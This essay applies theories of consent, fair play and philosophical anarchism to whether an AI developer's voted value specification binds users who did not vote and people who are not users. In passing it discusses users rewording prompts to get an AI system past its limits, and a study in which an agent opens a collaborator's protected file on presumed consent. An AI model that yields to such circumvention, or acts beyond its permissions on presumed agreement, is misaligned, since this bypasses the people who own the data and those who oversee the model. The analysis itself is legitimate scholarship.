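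Estlund applies this to democracy by arguing that citizens ought to consent to a good democratic system and therefore must obey it whether or not they do. If he is right, he has solved what Edmundson (2011) calls the "problem of massive nonconsent", that most people have never agreed to their government. Edmundson doubts that Estlund has solved it, because normative consent lacks too many of the features that make ordinary consent persuasive.

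Gopal Sreenivasan objected in 2009 that the appeal to consent is unnecessary, because whatever makes it wrong for Joe to refuse, such as the needs of the injured and the attendant's training, also gives him a reason to follow her instructions. Enoch thinks Estlund's version is especially vulnerable to this objection because it is about what Joe ought to do. A defender could reply that a duty to help the injured doesn't put any particular person in charge of Joe, and that consent is needed for that.

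In *Against Normative Consent*, Frank asks what Joe has a duty to agree to. If he already has a duty to obey the attendant, agreeing adds nothing. If he has only a general duty to help, he can choose how, and obeying her is only one option. Frank compares this to neighbours who have promised to lend each other one garden tool a month. Each has to agree to lend a tool but may choose which, so a neighbour can't take the hedge trimmer just because its owner had to lend him something.

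A developer could use Estlund's argument to void the 200 votes against its value specification only if refusing the specification were wrong. A voter can mistakenly reject a good specification without wronging anyone, just as a patient can make a poor choice of treatment. Her refusal would be more like Joe's if it left people in serious danger, for example because no safe system could operate without her agreement. It is hard to imagine one vote in 1,000 having that effect. The developer can also redraft the specification and ask again, whereas the attendant has to act at once.

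Frank's point about choice applies here too. Even if everyone had a duty to accept some decent set of rules for AI, several specifications might qualify, and the outvoted voter could support a different one. A few rules, such as the ban on helping to make biological weapons, may have no decent alternative. But people already have a duty not to make such weapons, so the developer doesn't need their hypothetical consent to defend the ban.

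The developer also wants permission, and wrongly refusing permission is still refusing it. Suppose a man could easily save his cousin's life by donating blood and selfishly refuses. He acts badly, but the doctors may not take his blood by force. A defender of Estlund's idea could confine it to authority, where a void refusal leaves someone with a duty but gives nobody the right to touch him. The idea would then not help a developer that wanted to use people's private conversations. The vote itself would also be odd if every refusal were void from the start, because the developer would have invited people to choose when only one answer could count, and it wouldn't have needed the 800 approvals.

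### How a machine could work out what humanity would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligent AI should start by working out what humanity would want under better conditions. This closely resembles hypothetical consent with a machine calculating the answer, though Yudkowsky doesn't describe it as consent. In his simplest example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but in another sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this second kind of wanting Fred's volition.

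The AI would predict what people would want under four conditions:

- They knew more, as Fred would if he knew where the diamond was.
- They thought faster, so that they could find better solutions and consider more arguments.
- They were more the people they wished they were. If Fred wants to kill a man out of hatred, but also wants to become someone who doesn't hate, the AI wouldn't count the killing as his volition.
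- They had "grown up farther together", which means that the AI would also predict how people would influence one another.

The AI would then look for convergence. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanation of the proposal, gives the example that nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, but people might never agree on pizza toppings. The AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips but not intervene over toppings. Requiring convergence therefore limits what the AI does to people based on a prediction of what they would want.

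Under Yudkowsky's idea of convergence, a weak and confused preference of 60 percent of people could lose to a strong and clear preference of 10 percent. He also wanted the AI to need more agreement to steer humanity towards a particular future than to prevent something, and to "listen carefully for 'no'". But he says in the same essay that he changed his mind within two days of writing this. He worried that these rules would make it too hard to replace the programmers' original design, and thought they might belong in a later system that humanity chose for itself.

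Convergence also does not mean that everyone agrees. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is 99 percent confident that between 78 and 82 percent of people would accept some proposal, and says that this might be enough for designing the next system. The range is almost the same as the margin of error in the running case. Among a billion users, 180 to 220 million would not accept the proposal even under ideal conditions, so a computed vote can also leave a minority outvoted.

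### Whether the calculation favours anyone

Defenders of coherent extrapolated volition say that it gives nobody special treatment. Yudkowsky writes that the programmers do not deserve a larger vote than anyone else. Arbital calls it roughly the "least jerky" thing to do with a superintelligence, because an AI that followed only its makers' wishes would be unfair to everybody else. Arbital also argues that people who disagree about values can still agree on the method. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron can both accept an experiment to measure it, especially before they know the result. Like people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, they can't favour a method for its answer if they don't know what the answer will be.

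Somebody still has to decide whose wishes to include. Arbital includes all living people, even small children and isolated tribes who have never heard of AI. It leaves out animals, the dead and people not yet born, though the AI would protect their interests if enough living people would want it to. A commenter on the page points out that one could equally well include future generations, or weight people by their current influence. The commenter adds that equal weights would sharply reduce the influence of most researchers, investors and regulators, who might therefore fight the plan.

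The result can also depend on what would happen if people failed to agree. Suppose the AI worked out a bargain by assuming that, without one, it would pick a dictator at random. This could be very unfair, even though everyone would have the same chance of being picked. If 1 percent of people wanted to create a hell 100 times as bad as everyone else's heaven is good, the expected value of having no bargain would be 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. Everyone else would prefer a future worth nothing to that risk, so the 1 percent could demand practically everything. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with this objection and agrees that nobody should start from a random dictator.

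Another danger is that most people would vote to disenfranchise the rest, and Yudkowsky calls an 80 to 20 percent split of this kind "a real possibility". He refuses to write a bill of rights into the starting design because he thinks he would get some of the rights wrong and impose his own views. He suggests that a Last Judge, someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, might look at the predicted outcome and decide only whether to proceed.

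Arbital proposes a more elaborate check. The AI would work out what the people who contributed to the project would want under the same ideal conditions, and these idealised contributors could accept or reject the plan computed for everyone. If they rejected it, the AI would try again, leaving out those parts of people's wishes that, given unchecked power, would lead to everyone else being ignored. If they rejected the second plan too, the AI would shut down safely. This might prevent a disaster, but it gives the contributors a veto that no one else has. Arbital defends the veto by arguing that people needn't let their own power be used against them. That is a reasonable argument for refusing to build something, but accepting it means giving up the claim to favour nobody.

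### When the idealised self disagrees with the real person

Suppose the AI calculates that the outvoted voter would approve the specification if she knew more and had thought about it longer, but she hears this and still objects. Yudkowsky thinks such an objection should be final between human beings. If Fred says that he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are bad at guessing what others would want and too eager to interfere with them for their own good.

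He allows a superintelligence to go further. It would give some weight to a person's present decision, but her predicted horror at the results could outweigh it. He also says that the AI's conclusions have "no moral authority" and that nobody has to change her mind to match them, which agrees with Stark's view that hypothetical consent doesn't create obligations. But the AI would still act on its conclusions, and a person with no duty to obey can still object to what someone does to her.

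How much weight the prediction deserves depends on what Yudkowsky calls distance. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained the matter to her, while at a long distance she would find her own extrapolated wishes incomprehensible. If a developer expects her to agree after a short explanation, it can explain the matter and ask for her real consent. If she would agree only after fifty years of learning and growth, the person agreeing is hardly the one who voted. Similarly, a surgeon couldn't justify operating on an unwilling woman of twenty by predicting that she would want the operation at seventy.

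The prediction also has to start from people as they are. More knowledge would correct a preference based on poor information, but it might not change one that someone adopted to avoid punishment. Blog of the APA's *consent and the formation of preferences* (2026) gives such a preference as an example of a weak basis for consent. The wish to be a better person might remove that preference, or the threat of punishment might have produced that wish too.

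Yudkowsky expects direct voting to replace this arrangement once people are wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. Until then, the AI would treat adults somewhat as a guardian treats children. That is easier to defend in an emergency that threatens everyone's survival, which is what he had in mind, than when a company chooses the values of a commercial product.

### Justifying AI systems to the people they affect

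More recent work on AI also draws on the idea of a fair agreement but makes smaller claims for it. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) criticise the view that AI systems should follow human intentions, or should simply be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that these goals give a system too little guidance when it affects several people at once, and neglect the need to justify its actions to everyone affected. They propose aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process. On this view, the non-user has a complaint even if the system did exactly what her insurer intended. The insurer and the developer would owe her a justification that she could reasonably be expected to accept, though giving her one wouldn't mean that she had consented.

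In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that an AI system approximate fair agreements when it can't bring everybody together. For a new and important question, real people might negotiate. In other cases the system could simulate the negotiation, ask what would happen if everyone followed a certain rule, or apply a rule that already works well in similar cases. It would spend more time and computing power on unusual or high-stakes cases.

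In one of their definitions, the ideal agreement is the one that gives the largest product when everyone's gains, compared with having no agreement, are multiplied together. Suppose one arrangement gives three people gains of 10, 10 and 1, and another gives each of them 5. The first has the larger total, 21 against 15, but the smaller product, 100 against 125. An arrangement that leaves anyone with no gain scores zero, however much the others benefit. This protects the non-user better than a majority vote does, but only if the comparison with having no agreement is fair. If her insurer has already made people wait a year for a human decision, even a careless assessment by the AI system may count as a gain.

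In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest a version centred on impartial deliberation. That could help with this problem, because impartial people would ask whether the insurer should have created the delay, whereas bargainers may take the delay as their starting point.

Levine and colleagues also tested whether language models could reason in these ways. They wrote 240 cases. In one, an AI agent must decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator it can't contact. In the easy half of the cases, following the usual rule gave the right answer. In the hard half, breaking the rule would benefit everyone involved, so the owner would presumably have waived her rights. Models told to rely on rules did well on the easy half and poorly on the hard half. Models told to simulate a negotiation got nearly everything right but wrote the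 longest answers. Models told to choose a method first fell in between on both accuracy and length.

The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, so the experiment shows that models can reproduce this kind of reasoning, but not that they can predict what a real owner would have said. The collaborator, like the unconscious patient, also can't be reached. If the agent could reach her with a short message, her presumed agreement would be a poor reason not to send one.

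### What a real vote adds to a computed yes

A developer might try to combine the two approaches. For example, its AI system might calculate that everyone would approve the specification under ideal conditions, and 800 of 1,000 real people might then vote for it. The calculation would cover people who never voted, and the vote would provide actual consent.

The vote may give the developer permission from the 800 people who approved, and it could also test the calculation. Suppose the AI system predicts how each of the 1,000 people will vote and gets 950 right. At that accuracy, it would be wrong about 50 million of a billion users. But the vote tests only the system's predictions of what people will actually say. When the outvoted voter says no, the developer can still claim that she would say yes under ideal conditions, and no ordinary vote could disprove that claim.

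To make the claim testable, the developer would have to state in advance which facts would change her mind. Someone independent could then explain those facts to her and ask her again. If she still refused, the prediction would have failed, at least for this small change in what she knows. If she agreed, the developer would have her real consent and would no longer need the prediction.

People can also vote to stop a plan that an AI system has computed. Levine and colleagues suggest that AI systems could argue on behalf of different groups and that a human committee could accept or reject the resulting bargains. Like Yudkowsky's Last Judge, such a committee might catch serious mistakes. Its approval would be a safeguard for everyone else but would not count as their consent.

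Actual and hypothetical consent can sometimes together justify what neither would justify alone. Suppose a patient has signed a form for an operation on her appendix, and while she is under anaesthetic the surgeon finds a bleeding vessel that the form doesn't mention. He repairs it because she would obviously want him to. Her signature didn't cover the repair, and her hypothetical consent alone would not have justified putting her under anaesthetic without asking. Together they justify what he did, because she put herself in his care and he filled a gap in her instructions as she would have wanted.

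The approver could be in a similar position. If she has knowingly agreed to let the system act for her, and a situation comes up that the specification doesn't cover, the system can reasonably do what she would have wanted until it can ask her.

This doesn't work when the actual consent and the hypothetical consent belong to different people. A prediction that one patient would consent doesn't become permission because another patient signed. The 800 approvals therefore add nothing to a prediction about the non-user or the user who was never asked. The outvoted voter has actually refused. In a related criticism of Estlund's theory, which combines duty with consent, Frank argues that combining the strengths of two grounds has no benefit if we also combine their weaknesses.

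Nobody can yet ask the person born later what she wants, so a prediction of her answer may be the best guide available. But unlike the unconscious patient, she may have to live under the decision for decades after she can speak for herself, so the prediction should count only until someone can ask her.

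## Fair play and obligations that come from receiving benefits

Three people share a flat and take turns cooking dinner. A fourth moves in, eats with them every night for a month and never cooks. She hasn't promised to cook, but most people would say she owes the others some meals. Philosophers explain this by the principle of fair play, which holds that people who benefit from others' cooperative sacrifices owe a fair share of the burden. The principle doesn't require real or hypothetical consent, so it might apply to users who never approved an AI system's values, if they benefit from other people's sacrifices.

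### How Hart and Rawls state the principle

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart was the first to state the principle concisely, in 1955. *The Principle of Fair Play* (Simmons, 1979) quotes his view that when people run a joint enterprise by rules that restrict their liberty, those who have kept the rules have a right to "a similar submission" from those who have benefited. Officials may enforce the rules, but people owe their obedience to the other participants.

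Rawls developed the idea in 1964. He describes a scheme with these features:

- People cooperate in a just scheme that benefits them all.
- They get the benefits only if everyone, or nearly everyone, cooperates.
- Cooperating costs each person something, or at least restricts her liberty.
- Someone who doesn't cooperate can still enjoy the benefits, as long as enough others do their part.

A person who has accepted the benefits of such a scheme has a duty to do her part.

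Simmons thinks some of these conditions are too strict. He imagines a community that bans watering lawns in the evening to keep up the water pressure, although half the members could water theirs without lowering it. A member in that half who waters his lawn anyway harms nobody, but he still takes advantage of those who obey the ban. Simmons also doubts that the whole scheme has to be just. Someone who accepts an unfairly small share of the benefits may owe a correspondingly small contribution.

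Fair play seemed able to bind far more people than consent can, because a person can accept a benefit without realising that it creates a duty, but can't consent without knowing that she is doing so. Since almost everyone benefits from courts and police, it seemed that almost everyone might have a duty to obey the law, including people who had never agreed to.

### Nozick's public address system

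The American philosopher Robert Nozick attacked the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Suppose you live in a neighbourhood with 364 other adults, some of whom find a public address system and start a programme of entertainment. They assign each adult a day of the year to play records, read the news and tell funny stories. You sometimes open your window and enjoy listening. After 138 days, your turn comes. Nozick thinks you don't have to take it, because you might prefer to have no broadcasts and keep your day.

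Suppose each of the other 364 broadcasts is worth 10p to you, and you would want £50 to give up a day. The broadcasts are worth £36.40 in total, so taking your turn would leave you £13.60 worse off. Nozick suggests that a defender of fair play should at least require that you gain more than you lose by doing your share. If each broadcast were worth 20p, they would total £72.80, which meets this condition. But Nozick doubts that even then you would have to do as much as neighbours who treasure the broadcasts. Simmons answers that a fair share need not be equal. You might owe an hour of broadcasting, while the enthusiasts each owed a day and a half.

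Nozick's other objection applies whatever the amounts involved. He argues that neither a person nor a group can simply give people benefits and then demand payment. If your neighbours threw books into your house, you wouldn't owe them the price, even if you enjoyed reading them. Otherwise people could take control of your time and money by giving you things you like.

### Accepting a benefit and merely receiving it

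Simmons agrees with Nozick about the broadcasts but thinks the principle still holds, because it applies only to people who have accepted a benefit. If a mad doctor kidnaps a man and injects him with a drug that makes him stronger and cleverer, the man has received a benefit without accepting it. To accept a benefit, a person must either try to get it and succeed, or take it willingly and knowingly.

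It is easiest to tell whether someone has accepted a benefit when she could easily have avoided it. Simmons calls such benefits "readily available" and gives the example of asking the police to watch your house while you are away. He calls a benefit "open" if people can't avoid it without considerable inconvenience. The safety from regular police patrols is open because people can avoid it only by leaving the area.

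Simmons uses an example to answer a possible objection, that people take part in a scheme only by agreeing to it and so fair play is just a form of consent. In a neighbourhood whose tap water has turned yellow, a majority votes to dig a public well. One man votes against it and angrily announces that he will have nothing to do with it. Once the others have dug the well, he takes some water from it every night, knowing that nobody will miss it. He has not consented, but he has gone out of his way to get the benefit, so Simmons thinks he owes a share of the cost.

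The outvoted voter could be in the same position if she keeps using the AI system. Her vote against the specification shows that she didn't consent to it, but it doesn't cancel whatever she owes to other users for benefits she has chosen to take.

Open benefits are a harder case. Simmons describes a neighbourhood whose residents spend their weekends gardening to make it beautiful. Willie, a tenant, enjoys the result but refuses to help, because he would rather live in an ugly neighbourhood than give up his free time. Simmons argues that Willie is not a free-rider, though many people would call him one. He compares Willie to a travelling salesman who works in the neighbourhood all week and enjoys the same gardens. It would be absurd to ask the salesman to pull weeds, and Simmons finds no important difference between the two men.

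A person can accept an open benefit only if she thinks it is worth the burden that comes with it and understands that it comes from people cooperating. Simmons thinks few citizens see their government's services this way. Some think they pay too much for them, and others see them as something they buy from the state with their taxes. He concludes that fair play gives few citizens, and probably none, a duty to obey the law.

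The political philosopher Richard Dagger replies that citizens do accept what the state provides, because they voluntarily use its roads and communications. But Klosko, in *The Moral Obligation to Obey the Law*, asks whether this is acceptance in any meaningful sense, since people can't avoid these benefits.

### Klosko on benefits that nobody can do without

In *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, Klosko (1987) argues that people can be obligated by a benefit they never accepted if it is important enough. He thinks Nozick's examples are persuasive because the benefits in them are trivial. Klosko imagines a small territory whose neighbours have announced that they will massacre its inhabitants. The inhabitants organise compulsory military service, but one man would rather go about his business. He never asked for protection and can't refuse it. Klosko thinks the man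 is obviously a free-rider all the same, and has a duty to serve.

In Klosko's account, people have a duty to contribute to a scheme that provides an open benefit if it meets these conditions:

- **The benefit is worth the cost.** It must clearly outweigh the burdens for the community as a whole, though not necessarily for each member.
- **The benefit is presumptively beneficial.** People need it for an acceptable life, so we can presume that they want it whatever else they want. Klosko's examples include physical security and protection from a hostile environment.
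- **The scheme shares benefits and burdens fairly.**

The defence of the Alamo in 1836 failed the first condition. A powerful Mexican army had surrounded the defenders, and Klosko thinks they had so little chance of success that they could not have obliged an unwilling man to stay and fight. But a soldier may have a duty to go on a mission that will probably kill him, provided that the defence effort as a whole is worth its burdens and his commanders chose him fairly.

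The presumption in the second condition can fail for someone with unusual beliefs. Klosko accepts that a person who really doesn't benefit enough from a good has no duty to help provide it. Simmons adds that a good may not benefit someone on balance if she strongly objects to its cost or to the way others provide it. A pacifist, for example, might say that an army doesn't benefit her on balance.

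Klosko also distinguishes his view from hypothetical consent. He thinks people owe something for national defence because they actually receive it, not because they would choose it if they could, although almost everybody would.

Governments also provide things that people could live without, such as parks. Klosko thinks that people who already owe support to a scheme because it provides security can be required to help with these too, as long as the whole package remains beneficial and fair. This is partly because the burdens of one public service are usually hard to separate from those of another. A developer would have trouble using this argument to defend a whole specification by appealing to its most important rule. Users can easily tell a ban on helping to make biological weapons from a rule against satirical poems, and the developer could drop the second without weakening the first.

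### Whether fairness or the need for help creates the duty

Simmons objected in 2005 that Klosko's theory is not really about fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he called it a "disguised Natural Duty theory". A natural duty is one that people have regardless of what they have done or received, such as the duty to help someone in danger. If the man in the threatened territory has to serve because lives are at stake, his neighbours' sacrifices for him seem irrelevant.

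Two of Klosko's earlier arguments bear on this objection. In the 1987 article, he pointed out that the duties he describes depend on what other people do. In *Political Obligation and the Natural Duties of Justice* (1994), he adds that natural duties are too weak to explain political obligations. We normally have to help a stranger only when we can do so without excessive risk or loss, but a person may die in military service. Klosko therefore thinks a duty to make such a heavy sacrifice has to come from the sacrifices others are making.

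We can test this by changing who provides the protection. Suppose a friendly country protects the territory for nothing and none of the inhabitants has to serve. The man who stays at home isn't taking advantage of his neighbours then, but he is if each of them serves for two years. He is just as safe and needs protection just as much in both cases, so fairness seems to make some difference. But Simmons also has a point, because Klosko relies on the importance of the benefit to explain why the man can't simply decline it, as he could decline to run the broadcasts. Klosko therefore needs both an essential benefit and other people's sacrifices to provide it.

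### Who benefits from a value specification and who pays

The most likely benefit of a value specification is a safer and more predictable AI system. A school can plan lessons around what the system will discuss with children, and a user can be fairly confident that it won't encourage her son to hurt himself. Most of these benefits are readily available, because people get them by choosing to use the system. There may also be an open benefit, since a system that refuses to help people make biological weapons makes everyone safer, including people who have never used it. Only this kind of protection could meet Klosko's standard of being something everyone needs for an acceptable life, and it would be worth much less if people could download an equally capable system for free that didn't refuse.

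Fair play applies only if these benefits depend on other people's sacrifices. The developer's staff do most of the work, but they get paid for it. The 800 approvers have given up very little. Suppose each of them spent three hours reading the specification, for a total of 2,400 hours. If we divided that time among a billion users, each would owe less than a hundredth of a second. The 200 people who voted no presumably read for just as long, so if reading created a debt, users would owe them too. And a fair return for serving on a panel would be to serve on one when your own turn came, as in Nozick's neighbourhood, rather than to accept whatever the panel had decided.

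The larger burden falls on people with a good reason to ask for something that the system refuses. A toxicologist, for example, may need information about a poison that the system withholds because a murderer could use it. Suppose she and an ordinary user each make 2,000 legitimate requests a year. If this restriction blocks one in 20 of her requests and one in 1,000 of the other user's, she loses 100 answers and the other user loses two. A specification could therefore meet Klosko's first two conditions and still share its burdens unfairly. The developer could reduce this unfairness by checking her credentials and giving her fuller access.

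The toxicologist bears this burden whether she approved the specification, voted against it or never heard of it. If users owe something to the people who put up with the system's limits, they owe it to many who didn't approve those limits, so the obligation doesn't come from the vote.

It is also doubtful that putting up with a refusal counts as cooperation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Durning argued in 2003 that people don't owe fair play to others who merely comply with a law and would have produced the same benefits without any real cooperation. A user who gets a refusal often has no choice but to comply, much as a shopper who finds a store locked after closing time isn't cooperating to give the staff their evening off. Simmons likewise thinks that participants in a cooperative scheme need some awareness that they are cooperating and a common purpose, which most users of a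 company's product probably lack.

Some users may be cooperating, though. Suppose a group of them know how to get around one of the system's limits but choose not to because they understand why it is there. They have given something up, and others may be safer as a result. They have a better claim to fair play from others than someone who ticked a box approving the limit and has never wanted to do anything it forbids.

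### When evading the system's limits is free-riding

Whether tricking the system past one of its limits is free-riding depends on what the limit is for. Suppose the developer allows each person 50 free questions a day so that everyone can get an answer at busy times. A man who opens ten accounts and asks 500 questions gets his answers faster because others have kept to their 50, so he is free-riding in the ordinary sense.

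Someone who tricks the system into helping with a biological weapon does something much worse, because he endangers other people's lives. This would be just as wrong if no other user had ever accepted a limit, so the wrong has little to do with unfairness.

A harder case is an engineer who knows a phrasing that gets the system to help her test the security of her own network. Other engineers know it too but don't use it, because criminals would soon learn it if it became common. If she uses it once, it will probably make no difference, just as one person watering his lawn won't lower the water pressure. But if Simmons is right about the lawn, she is still taking advantage of the others, who have accepted slower work to keep the method from criminals.

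A user who rewords her request until the system writes a satirical poem about her employer isn't free-riding. No one else had to give up a poem for her to get one, and her having it makes no one less safe. She may have broken the terms of service, but fair play gives her no further reason to follow the rule. So the principle can support some rules in a specification without supporting the whole specification.

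If a user has a duty of fair play, she owes it to the other users, not to the developer. Someone who pays for a gym membership still owes it to the other members to put the weights back, and the gym's owner can't waive that duty by charging her more. Likewise, paying for a subscription doesn't entitle a user to take more than her share of a limited service.

### Users who take the benefits and people who only feel the effects

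The unasked user opens the system every day to get its help, so she accepts a readily available benefit. Fair play fits her case better than tacit consent does, because it doesn't require her use to signal agreement or her to have heard of the vote. But Simmons says she may need to know that the benefit comes from other people's cooperation. If she thinks she is just using a company's product, she may not owe anything yet. The developer could tell her that a daily limit keeps the system available to everyone at busy times. If she kept using it after that, she would owe the other users the same restraint, even if she didn't think the specification was a good one.

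The non-user has not accepted anything, so on Simmons's view she has no duty of fair play. On Klosko's view she might have one if the system's limits protect her from something as serious as a biological attack. But he also says a community normally consists of the people who benefit directly from its scheme. Law and order in one territory may make life easier for people in the next, but he describes this as a "spillover" benefit. The non-user is rather like the people across the border. Even if she did owe something, it would be more like a duty not to publish ways to get round the limits. She wouldn't have to accept the system's decision to turn down her insurance claim, since her loss does nothing to prevent a biological attack.

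Her insurer might reply that she belongs to its own scheme, in which all customers gain from cheaper decisions. Suppose the system saves each of 1,000 customers £20 a year but wrongly rejects five valid claims of £3,000 each. The customers save £20,000 and lose £15,000, so they gain £5,000 as a group, but five people bear the entire loss. Klosko allows a community to impose heavy losses on a few fairly chosen people when it is defending itself, but slightly cheaper insurance isn't comparable. The insurer could also pay the five claims and still have £5,000 left, less the cost of finding its mistakes.

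A person born later receives the system's effects as a child without accepting them. If she chooses to use it as an adult, she will be in much the same position as someone who uses it today without having been asked about its values. Fair play has an advantage over founding votes because it doesn't require dead people to have made promises for her. Her obligation would depend on the restraint of people living at the time. If nobody still bore a burden for her benefit, she would owe nothing under this principle, however many people had approved the original specification.

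### Who decides what a fair share is

Even if someone owes a contribution, it doesn't follow that the other participants may decide what it is. *Fair Play and Discretionary Response* (Klosko, 2025) discusses this objection, which Jiafeng Zhu calls "a justificatory gap" between fair play and a duty to obey the law. Zhu and Brookes Brown give the example of John, a runner whose neighbours clean the local paths every Saturday. He refuses to join them but bakes them cakes every week, which they enjoy. He seems to have done his share without following their rules. Similarly, a user might offer to report security flaws to the developer instead of keeping to the limits.

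Klosko adds a case in which the demand itself is unfair. Clara's neighbours spend a weekend trimming the local trees and then tell her to paint the firehouse red. She likes the result of their work, and it may be worth more to her than the effort of painting. But the neighbours chose both tasks and gave her no say. A user who was never asked can make the same complaint about a specification that others have approved.

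Klosko accepts that people often have some choice about how to contribute. If a public radio station asks listeners for $10 a month, a listener who thinks the programmes are worth less may give less. But he denies that people have this choice when the benefit is indispensable. In his main example, Alicia turns 18 in a country that requires two years of military service, and offers to make documentaries about the army instead. If she may choose her own contribution, so may everyone else, and the country might end up without an army. People also tend to overrate their own efforts and favour their own interests, so many would honestly believe they had done enough when they hadn't.

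This is a good argument for a few of the rules in a specification. Reporting security flaws, for example, can't earn a user an exemption from the ban on helping to make biological weapons. The argument doesn't apply to rules that can vary from user to user, such as those about tone.

Where everyone has to follow the same rule, someone has to choose it. Klosko's *Fixed Content of Political Obligations* connects this problem with authority, which he describes as the state's right to substitute its judgement for its subjects' in various areas. A duty to do one's share doesn't by itself give anyone such a right. The man at the well owes his neighbours money or work for the water he takes, but his debt doesn't entitle them to choose his newspaper.

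In the 2025 article, Klosko thinks people should settle disagreements about what is fair democratically, because each side may be biased and democracy treats them as equals. Each person should have a vote and a chance to join the discussion. On this view, a scheme's fairness depends partly on whether its rules were chosen fairly. A ratification vote could then matter even though approving a document is not a sacrifice and one person's approval is not another's consent.

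The vote in the running case does little to meet this standard, since only 1,000 people took part. A defender could point out that Klosko thinks a draft lottery is fair if a country needs only half its adults to serve in the army. But that lottery decides who bears a burden, whereas the developer's lottery decides who gets power over everyone else. The developer's lottery might still be fair if everyone the rules affected could be drawn, if other people could put their arguments to those chosen, and if the group could rewrite the proposed rules instead of only accepting or rejecting them.

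A fair vote also can't make people participants in a scheme, just as Locke's majority could bind only those who had joined his political society. Willie, the tenant who wouldn't help with the gardening, belonged to the neighbourhood scheme only because its council had voted to make tenants members. Simmons thinks this gave him no duty to garden. If he is right, the developer must show that users have accepted the benefits of a cooperative scheme, or that nobody can do without the benefits, before a vote could help to settle what users owe.

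Fair play also tends to favour the existing scheme. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Normore's complaint that it is "a powerfully conservative principle", because people may have to support a scheme that benefits them even if another would have benefited them more. For example, an outvoted voter might be better off with the approved specification than with none, but better off still with one that let her discuss politics more freely. The usual reply is that people can do their share and still try to change the scheme. The developer could make this possible by letting users and affected non-users propose amendments and put them to a binding vote. Until it does, an outvoted voter who keeps to the daily limit may have done all she owes the other users, and she can still object to the developer writing the rules.

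## Philosophical anarchism and what can be justified without consent

If neither consent nor fair play gives most citizens a general duty to obey the law, philosophical anarchists may be right that most people have no such duty. They still think people should keep following many laws, so they need some other way to decide which rules people should follow, as does a developer whose users have not consented.

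### Wolff on autonomy

While teaching at Columbia University, the American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff promised a class that he would show how a state can have authority over people who remain free. Halfway through the semester he had to tell them that he had failed. In *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), he argues that no state can have such authority except a direct democracy in which every citizen agrees to every law.

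In Wolff's sense, a woman who gets a tax bill obeys the government only if she pays because it told her to. If she pays because she thinks hospitals need the money, she is acting on her own judgement, and a friend could have given her the same reason. Wolff then argues as follows:

1. Adults can choose how to act and can reason about their choices, so they are responsible for what they do.
2. Responsible people have a duty to work out for themselves what they ought to do. Wolff calls this autonomy.
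3. A person who accepts someone's authority acts on a command without making that judgement.
4. So nobody can fulfil the duty of autonomy and also accept that a state has a right to her obedience.

An autonomous person can still take advice. Wolff compares her to a mathematician who learns from colleagues by following their proofs, unlike someone who believes an explorer's reports of places he cannot see. A user could assess an AI system's explanation of a rule in the same way, and adopt the rule if the reasons convinced her. Learning that 800 strangers had approved the rule might make her look at the reasons again, but their approval could not replace those reasons.

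An anarchist can also do what she is told without obeying, if she has other reasons for doing it. A passenger on a sinking ship may follow the captain's orders because confusion would lead to deaths. Wolff points out that she would do the same if another passenger had started giving orders and everyone was following him. Wolff himself follows the law on holiday in Britain because he values public order and wants to avoid trouble, and he thinks an anarchist has only the same kinds of reason to follow the laws of her own country.

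Many philosophers reject the second step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections, that autonomy need not override every other value and that Wolff's argument seems to rule out promises as well as governments. For example, someone who has promised to feed a neighbour's cat should do it without deciding afresh whether it is the best use of her time. Simmons, an anarchist himself, calls Wolff's argument a "failed attempt". Wolff also admits that it can be reasonable to let a doctor decide one's treatment. If a patient may give up some autonomy for her health, Wolff needs to explain why a citizen may not give up some for peace and security.

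### Why Wolff rejects majority rule

Wolff's exception is a unanimous direct democracy, in which everyone votes on every law and a single vote against defeats it. Each member is then subject only to laws she has chosen herself. If the members unanimously adopt fair rules for arbitrating disputes, a member who loses her case has to accept the result even if she dislikes it, because she agreed to the rules. Wolff thinks such a democracy could work for a while in a community with a shared ideal, such as a kibbutz, or among people who all gain more by compromising than by leaving. In the running case, a unanimity rule would have given each of the 200 outvoted voters a veto.

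Majority rule is the usual substitute, and Wolff examines the arguments for it. One is that it works better than any other system. He replies that this may be a good reason to cooperate with a democracy, but that people could have the same reason to cooperate with a kind and competent king, and that it gives neither a right to be obeyed.

Another argument is that citizens promised at the start to accept majority decisions. Wolff agrees that such a promise would bind them but calls the result "voluntary slavery", because they would have to obey laws they had rejected. He adds that they could just as well have promised to obey a dictator chosen by lot each day, so the promise doesn't give majorities any special claim to obedience. Likewise, a developer could make its 1,000 voters promise to accept the result, but a promise to let the 200 decide would bind them equally.

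Wolff spends longest on Rousseau's claim that an outvoted citizen was mistaken about what she really wanted. He imagines a traveller who asks for the Boston train and runs towards the wrong platform. A conductor who pushes him onto the right train stops him doing what he is trying to do but gets him where he wants to go. This works because the conductor knows where the trains are going, whereas nothing guarantees that a majority is right about the common good. Wolff suspects that Rousseau confused the question of which law serves the common good with the question of which law will win the vote. If everyone votes for the option she expects to win, the majority is always right about which option will win, but the losers learn only how other people voted.

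Wolff has a similar complaint about elections, in which a few candidates have to represent many combinations of views. If there are four issues, with three, four, two and three possible positions, a voter could hold any of 72 combinations. The problem is worse for an AI value specification. If people dispute only ten of its rules, and each has two plausible versions, the ballot offers just one of 1,024 possible specifications.

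Majorities can also be inconsistent. Suppose that 334 of the 1,000 voters rank three drafts in the order A, B, C; 333 rank them B, C, A; and 333 rank them C, A, B. Then 667 people prefer A to B, 667 prefer B to C, and 666 prefer C to A. Whichever draft wins, about two thirds of the voters would have preferred one of the others. A developer that knew these rankings could get the draft it wanted by choosing the order in which people voted on the drafts.

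### Simmons on good institutions and unwilling people

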